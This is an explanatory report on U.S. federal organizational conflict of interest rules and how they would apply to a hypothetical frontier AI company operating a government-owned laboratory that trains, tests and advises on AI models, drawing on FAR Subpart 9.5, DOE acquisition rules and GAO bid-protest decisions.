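# Conflict of interest rules for AI companies that run government laboratories

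## Who runs government laboratories and what an organizational conflict of interest is

A company has an organizational conflict of interest (OCI) when its other activities or relationships may bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in winning a government contract. For example, a consulting firm that scores bids for an agency has an OCI if its sister company is one of the bidders. U.S. federal purchasing rules require officials to look for these conflicts before signing a contract and to deal with the serious ones.

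The rules strongly affect laboratories that the government owns but pays outside organizations to run, usually universities, nonprofit institutes or industrial contractors. The operator sees confidential material belonging to the government and its suppliers, and may have to evaluate what those suppliers sell. A company that sells frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) would be a harder case if it also ran a government laboratory for frontier AI, because the laboratory would be working on the company's own products and its rivals'.

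### Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army Corps of Engineers relied on contractors for the Manhattan Project, the program that built the atomic bomb. Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Department of Energy (DOE) later inherited it. The original aim, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, was to recruit the best scientists and engineers and complete the work.

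At the three nuclear weapons laboratories, the government owns the site, defines what it needs and pays for the work, while a contractor, here called the operator, runs the facilities, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). The operator handles day-to-day management. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets the objectives of the research programs and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and public money.

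The staff work for the operator and are not civil servants, which was much of the arrangement's appeal. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) explains, so a laboratory can compete for people whom a government department would struggle to hire. The employer may be a separate subsidiary that runs the laboratory, as at Sandia National Laboratories (2012), whose staff then worked for a company wholly owned by the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

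DOE reimburses the operator for all its allowable costs, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, explained in *National Laboratories* (1999). The operator usually also receives a fee that depends on the department's yearly evaluation. Under several laboratory contracts, it can also earn up to fifteen further terms after a five-year base term. DOE spent almost $193 billion on such contracts in fiscal years 2006 through 2016, and GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) found that operators generally received high ratings and more than 90 percent of the available incentives. Three times in those years, an operator got half or less of its available fee because of a major accident and safety and security problems. In an ordinary year, the operator can count on most of its fee. If it also has a large business outside the laboratory, the yearly evaluation may be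 a rather small part of what it stands to gain or lose.

A management and operating (M&O) contract is an agreement under which the Department of Energy (DOE) has an outside organization run a laboratory or plant. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines these contracts in *Management and Operating Contracts*. The site must be government-owned or government-controlled, and it must work wholly or mainly on major programs of the agency that signs the contract. The operator must keep the work at least substantially separate from its other business. An agency may not use an M&O contract to hand over the supervision of government personnel, regulatory powers or the setting of basic government policy. The listed prohibitions do not include advising officials who then make the decision.

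M&O contracts tend to last a long time, so an OCI missed before award could persist for decades. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and the research institute Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965. Neither contract had been reopened to competition when the DOE Office of Science compiled its table of operators. Because the government often has limited power to replace an operator once work is under way, the Federal Acquisition Regulation directs contracting officers to take "extraordinary steps before award" to satisfy themselves on several points, including that the contract adequately covers OCIs.

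The second term, federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), describes the status of the laboratory itself. An FFRDC is a research body that an agency sponsors and an outside organization runs. It exists to meet a long-term need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The ten Office of Science laboratories and the three weapons laboratories are all FFRDCs run under M&O contracts.

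Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a laboratory with FFRDC status gets access to government and supplier data beyond what a normal contractor would see, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must operate with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and be free from organizational conflicts of interest. The government does not intend it to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private companies. The same provision allows an industrial firm to operate an FFRDC if the center is autonomous or an identifiable separate unit of its parent, so being a business does not by itself make an AI company ineligible. Its suitability depends on whether separating the unit is enough to free the laboratory from the parent's continuing commercial interests.

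### The two principles behind the conflict rules

The general conflict rules are in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*. Section 9.505 gives two underlying principles. The first is to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment. The second is to prevent unfair competitive advantage, such as when a bidder has confidential information that its competitors lack about how an agency will choose the winner. The government is rewriting the subpart along with the rest of the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

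Either biased judgment or an unfair competitive advantage is enough for an OCI. A company that gives honest advice may still gain information that no competitor has, and one that learns nothing of value may still be a poor judge of a product because it makes the product. Subpart 9.5 covers potential conflicts as well as actual ones, and it covers work under a current contract that would create a conflict in a later purchase. It applies to nonprofit organizations as well as companies, and it names some kinds of work in which conflicts are more likely, including consulting, management support and technical evaluation.

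The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign a contract for the government, must identify and evaluate potential OCIs as early in a purchase as possible, and must "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before award. The Federal Acquisition Regulation calls for common sense, good judgment and sound discretion, applied to the facts of each case with help from lawyers and technical specialists, rather than a formula.

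An OCI does not automatically disqualify a company, however. Under the same rules, the officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless a conflict exists that nobody can avoid or mitigate. Before withholding an award on this ground, the officer must give the company reasons and a chance to respond. The officer should also avoid needless delay and paperwork.

### How GAO sorted conflicts into three types

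Lawyers and contractors now sort organizational conflicts of interest into three types. These come from *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a GAO decision on a bid protest, which is a losing bidder's challenge to a contract award. Subpart 9.5 does not name the three types.

The contract, worth more than $2.5 billion, was for managed health care for military families and retirees in California and Hawaii. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, had helped the agency draft the request for proposals and then played a leading part in evaluating the bidders' costs. The winner, QualMed, planned to give a subcontract of about $183 million to a company with the same corporate parent as Lewin-VHI, so Lewin-VHI was helping to decide whether its sister company would get the work.

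To analyze the case, GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995) sorted the situations in the FAR and in earlier decisions into three groups:

- Unequal access to information: a contractor learns something nonpublic while working for the government, and this may help it win a later contract against competitors who lack it.
- Biased ground rules: a contractor helps to set the terms of another contract, for example by writing the specifications, and could tilt the competition toward itself.
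- Impaired objectivity: a contractor's work for the government could require it to evaluate itself or a related company, so that its advice may not be impartial.

Unequal access concerns only competitive advantage, and GAO saw no question of bias in it. Impaired objectivity concerns judgment. Biased ground rules can involve both principles, because a company that drafts an agency's requirements may slant them and will in any case know them before anyone else does.

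The health care case involved only impaired objectivity. There was no evidence that the sister company received inside information through Lewin-VHI, so unequal access did not apply. Neither did biased ground rules, because Lewin-VHI had essentially finished its work on the request for proposals before it learned of the subcontract. GAO upheld the protests because of impaired objectivity and recommended that the agency terminate QualMed's contract. It also saw no reason to distinguish between a firm and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls or that share a controlling owner with it), at least for biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. If that reasoning holds for laboratories, an operator cannot avoid those two types of conflict simply by putting the laboratory in a subsidiary.

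The laboratories have since adopted the same scheme in their own staff manuals. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, a page of its code of conduct, describes the three types in much the same words. It defines impaired objectivity somewhat more broadly, expressly including a share in the proceeds from selling a product.

In an OCI, the conflicting interest belongs to a company rather than an individual. An official has a personal conflict of interest if they own shares in a bidder or are negotiating for a job there. Personal conflicts have their own rules in Part 3 of the FAR, the subject of Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026). The official can sell the shares or leave the decision to a colleague. Handing the decision to a colleague doesn't resolve an OCI, because the colleague works for the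 same company. The agency in the health care case missed this distinction. It was reassured that the Lewin-VHI evaluators had no personal financial stake in the result, but GAO answered that the conflict was "an organizational, not an individual" one. GAO didn't need evidence that any evaluator was actually biased, and it had none.

### AI companies at the national laboratories

AI companies already work with the national laboratories as suppliers and research partners. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Los Alamos running OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Judging by its content, the analysis dates from the second half of 2025. By then, Congress had given DOE $150 million, available through 2026, for its laboratories to build AI models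 for science with industry. The laboratories have decades of scientific data and can generate more by simulation, which is valuable to companies running short of good training data. However, there is no known case of an AI company operating a national laboratory. The DOE Office of Science's table of operators for its ten laboratories lists universities, Battelle and companies formed to run a particular laboratory, but no AI developer. The table is several years old and omits the weapons laboratories, so it does not establish who operates every national laboratory in late 2026.

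### The example vendor

To see what the rules would do with such a company, it helps to have one with definite figures. The example vendor is an invented example. It develops frontier AI models and has $50 billion in yearly revenue, of which $400 million comes from selling models to federal agencies. The government proposes to make it the operator of a new, government-owned AI laboratory that costs $2 billion a year to run. The laboratory would have three jobs:

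(a) to train models for the government;

(b) to test the example vendor's models and those of its rivals;

(c) to advise agencies on what AI to buy.

Describing a conflict only as a percentage of a company's revenue or earnings can mislead. In the health care case, the affiliated companies told the agency what percentage of earnings the subcontract represented but left out the dollar amount, and GAO criticized them for making the conflict look less significant than it was. GAO regarded $183 million, spread over several years, as a very substantial sum. Federal model sales are only 0.8 percent of the example vendor's revenue, and a company might reasonably ask why it would risk its reputation for so little, but those sales come to more than twice that sum every year.

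The $2 billion is five times the example vendor's federal sales, but under a cost-reimbursement contract most of it would go to salaries, computers and electricity, and the operator would keep only the fee. The vendor may well have more at stake in its other $49.6 billion in sales. Banks and hospitals that buy AI could take notice of how a government laboratory rates the models on the market, and one of those models would belong to the company running the tests.

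## Which agreements the conflict rules cover

The example vendor would sign a single contract to run the laboratory, with conflict terms from several sources. Subpart 9.5 of the FAR would generally apply whichever agency signed. The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR), which adds that department's rules to the FAR, would apply only to a DOE laboratory. The duties of an FFRDC would apply only if the sponsoring agency gave the laboratory that status. The vendor might also sell its models to the laboratory or join it in a research partnership, and the conflict rules cover some of those agreements weakly or not at all.

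### The contract to run the laboratory

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) gives contracting officers principles and examples but no ready-made contract language. Under the subpart, an officer who decides to restrict a contractor's other business must write a clause stating the nature and length of the restriction. Several agencies have drafted their own conflict clauses. The Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a proposal to replace the subpart, mentions clauses from the Department of Homeland Security, the Environmental Protection Agency and DOE.

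The Department of Energy's conflict of interest clause, 952.209-72, already requires contractors to disclose conflicts to the department. Section 970.0905 of the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (*Subpart 970.09—Contractor Qualifications*) requires every management and operating contract to contain a clause much like it, adapted to the laboratory's work.

The same section deals directly with the relationship between a laboratory and its operator's parent company, which Subpart 9.5 leaves to general principles. The contracting officer must see that the clause puts "appropriate restraints" on dealings between the people who run the facility and the parent and its affiliates. The restraints must cover:

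- personnel access to the facility, which here would mean deciding whether the example vendor's product engineers may enter a building where laboratory staff test rivals' unreleased models;
- technical transfer of information from the facility, such as test results or training methods that could improve the vendor's next model;
- the availability of "other advantages flowing from performance of the contract".

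Section 970.0905 does not define these other advantages. They could plausibly include spare computing time at the laboratory or an early chance to hire its best researchers. They might even include prestige, since the vendor could tell banks and hospitals that the government trusts it to run a national AI laboratory.

The word "appropriate" leaves the strictness of the restraints to the contracting officer, so two officers could write very different contracts. The list also mostly covers what the parent company can get from the laboratory, rather than pressure on the laboratory, such as a vendor executive phoning to ask for a more favorable test report. Because the list is a minimum, the officer may add a restraint on that kind of pressure, and probably should if the laboratory tests its own operator's products.

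An operator formed only to run one laboratory has little money of its own, so the Department of Energy looks for a performance guarantee. In this agreement, another company, usually the parent, promises to supply the resources and take on all the operator's contractual obligations. If the example vendor set up a laboratory subsidiary and signed a guarantee, it would also have to answer for the subsidiary's conflict obligations. That helps the government, because the subsidiary alone could hardly pay for a serious breach. But it also gives the vendor a financial reason to supervise the subsidiary closely, even though the conflict clause is meant to keep the subsidiary at a distance from the vendor.

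The operator also buys a great deal on the government's behalf, so the contracting officer must ensure that the operator's policies for awarding subcontracts guard against biased work and unfair competitive advantage. The clause in an M&O contract must include an additional passage, Alternate I, for this purpose. The operator therefore has to look for conflicts in other companies. If the example laboratory hired an outside firm to help test models, the vendor's own employees would have to judge whether that firm was too close to the vendor or one of its rivals.

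Read literally, an FFRDC's duty to be free from OCIs is stricter than Subpart 9.5, which accepts a mitigated conflict. However, the duty falls on the laboratory. The FAR requires the agency's agreement with the laboratory to bar the laboratory from competing with ordinary companies for most federal contracts, but the agreement need not bar the parent company or its other subsidiaries. FFRDC status alone would therefore stop the laboratory, but not the example vendor, from bidding to supply an agency with a chatbot. Any limit on the vendor would have to come from the conflict clause.

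The codified FAR sets out these duties in section 35.017. In 2025, agencies began to use an overhauled text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Part 35* (2025). It puts the FFRDC rules in a new Subpart 35.4, with the general policy in section 35.402 and the agreements between agencies and centers in section 35.403. A laboratory contract drafted in late 2026 could cite either the old or the new section numbers.

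Which rules apply depends largely on which department owns the laboratory. Section 970.0905 would not apply to a laboratory owned by the Department of Commerce, for example. A contracting officer there could still write the same restraints into the contract under Subpart 9.5, but no DEAR provision would require it.

### The unfinished reform

Officials have been trying to modernize Subpart 9.5 for fifteen years. The agencies that issue the FAR proposed new conflict rules in April 2011 and withdrew them in March 2021, partly because so much time had passed. In December 2022, Congress enacted the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. It directed the FAR Council, the officials responsible for the regulation, to add definitions of the three types of conflict, current examples, and standard clauses that agencies could adapt. Agencies would then have to update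 their own conflict procedures to match. The Act gave the Council 18 months, until June 2024.

The Council missed the deadline. On January 15, 2025, the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA published a proposed rule, FAR Case 2023-006. According to the Federal Register, it would move the conflict rules from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to a new Subpart 3.12, on business ethics. The three types, which GAO devised in 1995, would appear in the FAR by name for the first time. Bidders would have to disclose their conflicts with their offers, and contractors would have to report any that arose later. The proposal also adds terms on firewalls and on when an officer may accept the risk of biased judgment.

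The public comment period ended on March 17, 2025. Four weeks later, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR to keep only provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The Council first posted model text for each part, and agencies adopted it through deviations, which are authorized departures from the codified regulation.

These deviations changed the conflict rules very little. According to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Koses, 2025), GSA's version of Part 9 keeps Subpart 9.5 with plain-language edits. The Council had not carried out the 2022 Act, because the Act calls for new clauses and the new Part 9 left the existing ones unchanged. The memorandum nonetheless lists the Act among the statutory requirements that the new text retains.

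GSA's memorandum governs only GSA's own purchases. *FAR Overhaul*, the official list of deviations, shows that DOE has adopted the new Part 1, and *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the model text for each part. A DOE contracting officer is therefore probably working from the plain-language version.

In September 2025, the Council released new text for Part 3, the obvious place for the 2025 proposal, but left the proposal out. The law firm Schwabe reported that the Council would deal with the matter in a separate rulemaking. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Fox Rothschild, also describes a policy that the Council planned to issue later.

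The overhaul entered its formal stage in June 2026, when the White House budget office announced the first of three releases of proposed rules, which included a new Part 3 (OMB, 2026). Greenberg Traurig considers the most substantive change in that part to be a procedure for deciding whether a bidder has properly marked information as proprietary. The firm's summary of the changes includes nothing from the 2025 conflict proposal.

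On July 20, two Democratic and two Republican senators wrote to Kevin Rhodes, then head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, pointing out that the conflict rules were still unfinished two years after the deadline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). They asked for a timeline and an account of any reviews other agencies still had to complete.

Another set of overhaul proposals followed on September 18, covering Part 9, which now contains Subpart 9.5, and the parts that govern M&O contracts and FFRDCs. Comments were due on October 19, and the Council gave no date for final rules. In October, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) confirmed that Rhodes, the official to whom the senators wrote, was staying on in a limited role to help complete the work. That role may not include the conflict rule.

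As of early December 2026, the Council appears not to have issued a final version of the 2025 proposal. A laboratory contract signed now would follow the old Subpart 9.5 or an agency's lightly edited copy of it. That subpart lets the contracting officer word the clauses, so a careful officer could borrow language from the proposal without waiting for the Council. The vendor would then have agreed to those terms in its contract, and it would matter less whether the government ever adopted the rule.

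### Selling models to the laboratory

The 2025 proposal would make the conflict rules more detailed, but it would also remove some purchases from them. The present Subpart 9.5 is not limited to any kind of purchase. The proposed Subpart 3.12 would not apply to purchases below a dollar threshold, contracts for commercial products, or subcontracts for commercial products or commercial services. A commercial product is, roughly, something of a type that private customers also buy. An AI model that banks and hospitals already buy would fit that description if the vendor delivered it as a product.

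Whether the exemption applied would depend on the form of the sale:

| Sale of the example vendor's model | Current Subpart 9.5 | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An agency buys a copy to run on its own computers | Covered | Exempt, if the copy counts as a commercial product |
| An agency buys access to a model that the vendor runs | Covered | Covered, if access counts as a commercial service |
| The laboratory's operator buys either one under a subcontract | Covered only through the terms of the operator's contract | Exempt |

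The difference between a product and a service is not obvious for AI models, and the vendor could offer the same model as either. If officials counted a downloaded copy as a product, a vendor with a conflict would have some reason to sell copies.

The distinction would not matter, however, for a model sold to the laboratory. The operator would normally buy the model under its own contract with the government, so the sale would be an exempt subcontract either way. Subpart 3.12 would not apply if the example laboratory bought the example vendor's model, even though the buyer and seller would be related companies. If the laboratory were only a division of the vendor, there might be no subcontract at all, since a company cannot ordinarily contract with itself.

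The Federal Register explains the exemption by noting that federal law generally keeps new procurement statutes from applying to commercial purchases unless officials decide that an exemption would be against the government's interest. The Council intended to make that decision for services because the 2022 Act addresses consultants who work for both a regulator and the companies it regulates, and because services made up 61 percent of the larger contracts that agencies awarded under commercial procedures in fiscal year 2023. To justify exempting products, the Council relied on "the nature of commercial products" and on the protection the rules would already give in direct contracts for services.

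This is reasonable for office chairs, because delivering a chair involves no advice to the government and the buyer can see what it is getting. The example vendor's conflict comes from its work at the laboratory, where it gives advice, so selling an ordinary commercial model does not reduce that conflict.

The exemption would leave most of the operator's obligations in place. A contract to run a laboratory is not a contract for a commercial product, so Subpart 3.12 would cover the vendor's testing and advice. The DEAR would still require restraints between the laboratory and its parent. But the Federal Register predicts that the new FAR rules will eventually replace much of what agencies have written for themselves. The proposed standard clauses would not cover subcontracts for commercial products or services. If DOE replaced Alternate I with those clauses, it would lose a protection for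 purchases in which the laboratory chooses between its parent's products and those of its parent's rivals.

The vendor's $400 million in yearly sales to federal agencies would also be affected. Under the proposal, a bidder would have to declare whether it or an affiliate had unequal access to information, and whether any firewall it relied on had failed. Officers would leave this declaration out of solicitations for commercial products, so a vendor bidding to install its model at the Treasury would not have to declare what its laboratory had learned about the Treasury's needs. The government could protect itself by adding a limitation on future contracting to the agreement to run the laboratory, which would ban the vendor from competing for certain later contracts. Because the vendor would have agreed to the ban in advance, it would apply regardless of the terms of each later solicitation.

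### Partnerships outside ordinary procurement

Government laboratories also work with companies under agreements that are not purchases. In a cooperative research and development agreement, a laboratory and a company share staff, equipment or results, and the company may contribute money, but the government does not pay the company. Congress allows some agencies, including DOE, to sign "other transaction" agreements, which are binding but exempt from most procurement rules. Agencies use them largely for research and prototypes, often with companies that would not accept an ordinary federal contract. A memorandum of understanding may involve no payment.

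Subpart 9.5 applies to "contracts", and the FAR governs purchases of goods and services with appropriated funds. The conflict rules do not automatically apply to any of these partnerships. An agency can negotiate similar terms, but the officer has no general duty under Subpart 9.5 to look for an organizational conflict of interest before signing.

DOE's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and computers, relies heavily on such partnerships. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and directed the department to work with outside organizations through cooperative research agreements, partnerships at its shared research facilities and other suitable arrangements. The next month, DOE announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The order calls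 for standard policies on intellectual property, data access, cybersecurity and the vetting of partners, which would help control what a company can see and keep but are not an OCI review of its other business.

The conflict terms that apply to a Genesis Mission project therefore depend on the agreement covering each piece of work. If DOE pays a company for computing under an ordinary contract, Subpart 9.5 applies. If the company contributes its models under a memorandum of understanding, the subpart does not apply, and the company has only the conflict duties it has agreed to. In both cases, the laboratory's operator remains bound by its M&O contract. This is somewhat reassuring for most partnerships, because a university or research institute with no AI product to sell runs the laboratory.

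The example vendor would have no such intermediary at its own laboratory. A cooperative research agreement at a contractor-operated laboratory is usually between the operator and the outside company, so the vendor could have an interest in both sides. The DEAR would help, because its restraints on information and "other advantages" apply to the operator no matter how the parent tries to obtain them. At any other laboratory, the vendor would be an ordinary partner, and those restraints would not apply to it.

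Whether a company is paid is a poor guide to the size of its conflict of interest. An unpaid partner may gain useful scientific data and learn a good deal about what the government will want to buy next. One argument for leaving partnerships outside the rules anyway is that a company that lends a laboratory its model for a chemistry experiment can rarely influence a purchase, and that disclosures and firewalls might drive it away.

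The current rules can still apply to some of this afterward. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's test for inside information about how an agency will choose a winner does not depend on how the company got the information. The 2025 proposal is narrower in places. Under it, a company would create biased ground rules only if it influenced a later purchase "as part of its performance of a Government contract". Suppose the example vendor, as an unpaid partner at another DOE laboratory, helped staff there describe the model they needed, and DOE then invited bids on that description. The definition would not cover the vendor, because its influence on the purchase did not come from performing a government contract.

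The proposed policy on unequal access has a similar limit. It covers information that the government provides through another government contract, or that reaches a bidder indirectly through former officials or other contractors' employees. An agency could argue that the policy also covers information from a partnership, since the proposed definition of unequal access does not mention a contract. Putting the restriction into the partnership agreement at the start would be safer.

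### Agencies with their own conflict statutes

Section 9.502(d) also excludes from Subpart 9.5 any purchase that is subject to an agency-specific statute on organizational conflicts. The 2025 proposal would narrow this exclusion, so that officers would set aside the general rules only where those rules conflict with such a statute.

The best-known example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants and has its own regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Subpart 2009.5—Organizational Conflicts of Interest*. The concern is that a company might advise the commission on reactor safety while earning much more from the utilities that own the reactors. If the NRC hired the example vendor to assess AI systems for control rooms, the vendor would have to satisfy the commission's rules even if DOE had already approved its arrangements for the laboratory.

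The statute behind those rules, section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, covers contracts, agreements and "other arrangements" for research, evaluation and technical support. The commission must obtain information about possible conflicts before it enters into any of them. Congress could write a similar provision for a government AI laboratory, which would require unpaid partners to disclose their interests just as paid contractors would.

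## When the operator helps write the requirements (biased ground rules)

A company creates biased ground rules when it tilts a competition by helping to write the terms. The example vendor runs this risk mainly in job (c), advising agencies on what AI to buy, because the laboratory would draft capability tests, security requirements and purchase specifications for the kind of model the vendor sells.

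Two sections of the Federal Acquisition Regulation address biased ground rules. Section 9.505-1 covers a contractor that guides the technical work on a whole system, and section 9.505-2 covers one that writes specifications or work statements. Both keep the contractor from supplying what it helped to define. The plain-language text that agencies now use has the same section numbers, according to Schwabe's comparison of the old and new versions, *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025).

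### Guiding the work on a system

Section 9.505-1 applies to a contractor that provides "systems engineering and technical direction" for a system without having overall responsibility for developing, assembling or producing it. Ramo-Wooldridge had this role in the Air Force's ballistic missile program in the 1950s. Such a contractor may not supply the system or any of its major components, or be a subcontractor or consultant to a company that does.

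Systems engineering means doing substantially all of five things: determining specifications, resolving problems where parts of the system meet, developing test requirements, evaluating test data and supervising design. Technical direction similarly combines writing work statements, setting parameters, directing other contractors and settling technical disputes. A company doing this work decides what the system will be and oversees the other companies building it, so the rule keeps that company from favoring its own products.

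The ban covers only the system on which the company does the engineering work. In the regulation's first example, Company A provides systems engineering and technical direction for the powerplant of a group of Navy submarines. It may not supply turbines, drive shafts or propellers, but it may sell the Navy navigation equipment for the same submarines, because the system is the powerplant, not the whole submarine. In another example, the government cancels system X and later develops system Y, which serves the same purposes in a fundamentally different way. The company that did the engineering work on system X may supply system Y if another company has the engineering role on Y.

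Suppose the example laboratory guides an entire Treasury project to build an AI system for screening tax returns, using parts from several companies. The example vendor could not supply the model at the center of the system, even through another company. It could still sell the Treasury an office chatbot, much as Company A may sell navigation equipment. This holds even if both products run on the same underlying model, because the ban applies to the purchase rather than the technology. But a contracting officer who defined the system as "AI for the Treasury" would rule out both sales. The vendor would gain little by calling a new version of its model a different system, since an upgrade is hardly a fundamentally different way of doing the job.

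A laboratory that only designed tests and evaluated the results would do two of the five engineering activities. That is probably too few for section 9.505-1, so most of job (c) would fall under the second rule.

### Writing specifications and work statements

A specification describes the thing an agency will buy, and a work statement describes what the contractor must do. Section 9.505-2 has a separate ban for each.

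The first ban covers nondevelopmental items, which are roughly things that already exist. A company that writes complete specifications for such items, for use in a competitive purchase, may not supply those items as a prime contractor or subcontractor. The ban lasts for a reasonable period that includes at least the initial production contract.

The second ban is easier to trigger. A company that helps prepare a work statement for a competitive purchase may not supply the resulting system, its major components or the services. The same applies to a company that provides material "leading directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement.

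In the closest example to job (c), an agency hires Company A to write data system specifications and performance criteria, which the agency will then use to choose among commercial computers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation advises excluding Company A from the first hardware purchase that follows. Company A would be in much the same position if the agency were buying AI models instead.

In the rocket fuel example, Company A defines the performance characteristics that an agency will require of its fuels. Both sides know from the start that the agency will use these characteristics to choose a company to develop or produce the fuels, and Company A cannot receive that contract. A smaller contribution may also disqualify a company. In another example, the company suggests a training curriculum that the agency puts into its request for proposals, and the company cannot then do the training.

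These bans have several exceptions. A company may describe its own product at the government's request and still sell it, so the Treasury could ask the example vendor for the technical details of its model. Companies acting as industry representatives may also help refine specifications if government officials supervise and control the work. In the regulation's example, two toolmakers do this on behalf of a trade association, and both may still supply the item.

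The ban for work statements has its own exceptions. It does not apply if the company is the sole source, if it took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped prepare the work statement.

The exception for several contractors makes sense if rivals check one another's drafting, but the rule sets no minimum share of the drafting for each contractor. If the laboratory wrote forty pages and a rival commented on two, the vendor could still claim the exception. An officer should ask who wrote the requirements that could decide the competition.

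The sole-source exception rests on the idea that there is no competition to distort. But a company could make itself the sole source by writing requirements that only its own product meets, and Section 9.505-2 does not address this. Separate rules offer some protection by requiring agencies to justify buying without competition. Under a rewrite of those rules proposed in June 2026, contracting officers outside the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard could approve sole-source awards only up to $900,000, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

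### Why companies that do the development work may bid

The development exception matters most to a laboratory because it does development work. In the regulation's example, Company A develops new electronic equipment and prepares specifications as a result. Company A is still allowed to supply the equipment.

The reasoning in the Federal Acquisition Regulation is that agencies normally choose the most advanced companies for development work, and those companies naturally design around what they already know. They can often begin production sooner and with a better understanding of the product, which helps the government. The government has also often paid for the development. These companies gain a competitive advantage, but the regulation treats it as unavoidable and therefore not unfair.

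The obvious objection is that this favors incumbents. A developer can write its own methods into the specifications as easily as a consultant can, and probably more easily, because it knows the technology better. The company that wins the first contract then has a head start on the second, which puts rival bidders at a disadvantage whether or not that head start is considered unavoidable.

Even so, banning developers from production contracts would probably be worse. Many of the best companies would refuse development contracts if accepting one meant giving up production, and the government would have to pay another manufacturer to relearn what the developer already knew. The 2025 proposal would continue to let developers compete for production. According to the Federal Register, it would state that a "natural advantage" from earlier government work is not in itself unfair and tell officers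 to look for hard facts rather than innuendo.

The objection is stronger at an AI laboratory. An ordinary development contract ends when the equipment is ready, while a laboratory operator may stay for decades, training one model after another at public expense. If each model counted as development work for the next, the operator might never face a ban on anything based on those models.

### The Norfolk decision

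The work-statement rule was central to GAO's *Energy Systems Group* (2010), a decision on a bid protest. In August 2008, the Navy ordered a feasibility study on saving energy at Naval Station Norfolk, in Virginia, from a utility, Virginia Natural Gas, which used Energy Systems Group as a subcontractor. Energy Systems Group assessed 32 buildings for conversion from steam to gas heating, 53 for better lighting and 37 for water improvements, and estimated the costs. Energy Systems Group expected the utility to receive the follow-on contract without competition and to keep using it as a subcontractor.

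Then the 2009 economic stimulus provided money for the project, and the Navy concluded it had to hold an open competition. About 80 percent of the requirements in the new work statement came from the study. Energy Systems Group thought other companies might protest if it bid, so it asked the Navy whether it could. The contracting officer excluded the company, and GAO denied its protest.

The company mainly argued that it could not have rigged a competition that nobody expected, citing the word "predictably" in the rule. GAO replied that the phrase "directly, predictably, and without delay" describes the relationship between the subject matter of the contractor's material and the resulting work statement, so the rule can apply even if neither the contractor nor the agency foresaw the competition. Otherwise, an agency that changed its plans would have to either throw away useful material or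 let a company compete under rules it had effectively written.

Energy Systems Group also argued that it had only assessed what was feasible and that the Navy had made the final choices. But the study recommended particular projects and technical solutions, and the request for proposals told bidders to base their designs on it. A company that expected to do the work could have described it to suit its own strengths. GAO asked only whether the company was in a position to affect the competition in its own favor, "intentionally or not".

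The Navy had given every bidder a copy of the study, which might have dealt with unequal access to information. The conflict remained, though, because sharing the study could not undo Energy Systems Group's influence on the requirements.

The decision is a limited precedent. GAO defers to an agency that has seriously considered a conflict, so it held only that the Navy acted reasonably, not that every agency would have had to exclude the company. GAO also did not examine the exception for several contractors, although both the utility and its subcontractor had been involved in the study.

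A company can also acquire this type of conflict by hiring an official who helped write the requirements. The legal news service PubKGroup describes a Navy purchase of radar jamming equipment in which Northrop Grumman and L3 had both held earlier development contracts. A Navy employee who had worked with both companies helped write the specifications and the work statement. He negotiated a job with L3 while working on the purchase, and accepted it about a week after the Navy issued the request for proposals. GAO found that his actions created a biased ground rules conflict. The example vendor would have to watch for this too, since it would likely want to hire the officials who write an agency's AI requirements.

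An agency can partly protect itself by examining the requirements before anyone protests. In a case brought by the consulting firm Guidehouse, an agency employee with a personal conflict of interest had helped draft the solicitation. GAO denied the protest because the agency had considered whether the ground rules were biased and found that her role did not harm Guidehouse competitively.

### What the example laboratory could write

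The rules treat the tasks in job (c) quite differently from one another. The results below assume a competitive purchase. They apply whether the laboratory is a division or a subsidiary of the example vendor, because GAO treats a company and its affiliates alike for this type of conflict.

| The laboratory's task | May the vendor supply the result? |
|---|---|
| Writes the complete specification for a chatbot of a kind already on the market | No, at least until the initial production contract ends |
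| Helps the Treasury write a work statement for access to an AI model | No, unless an exception applies |
| Writes security requirements that an agency copies into its work statement | No, unless an exception applies |
| Trains a new model for the government and writes specifications based on that work | Yes, under the development exception |
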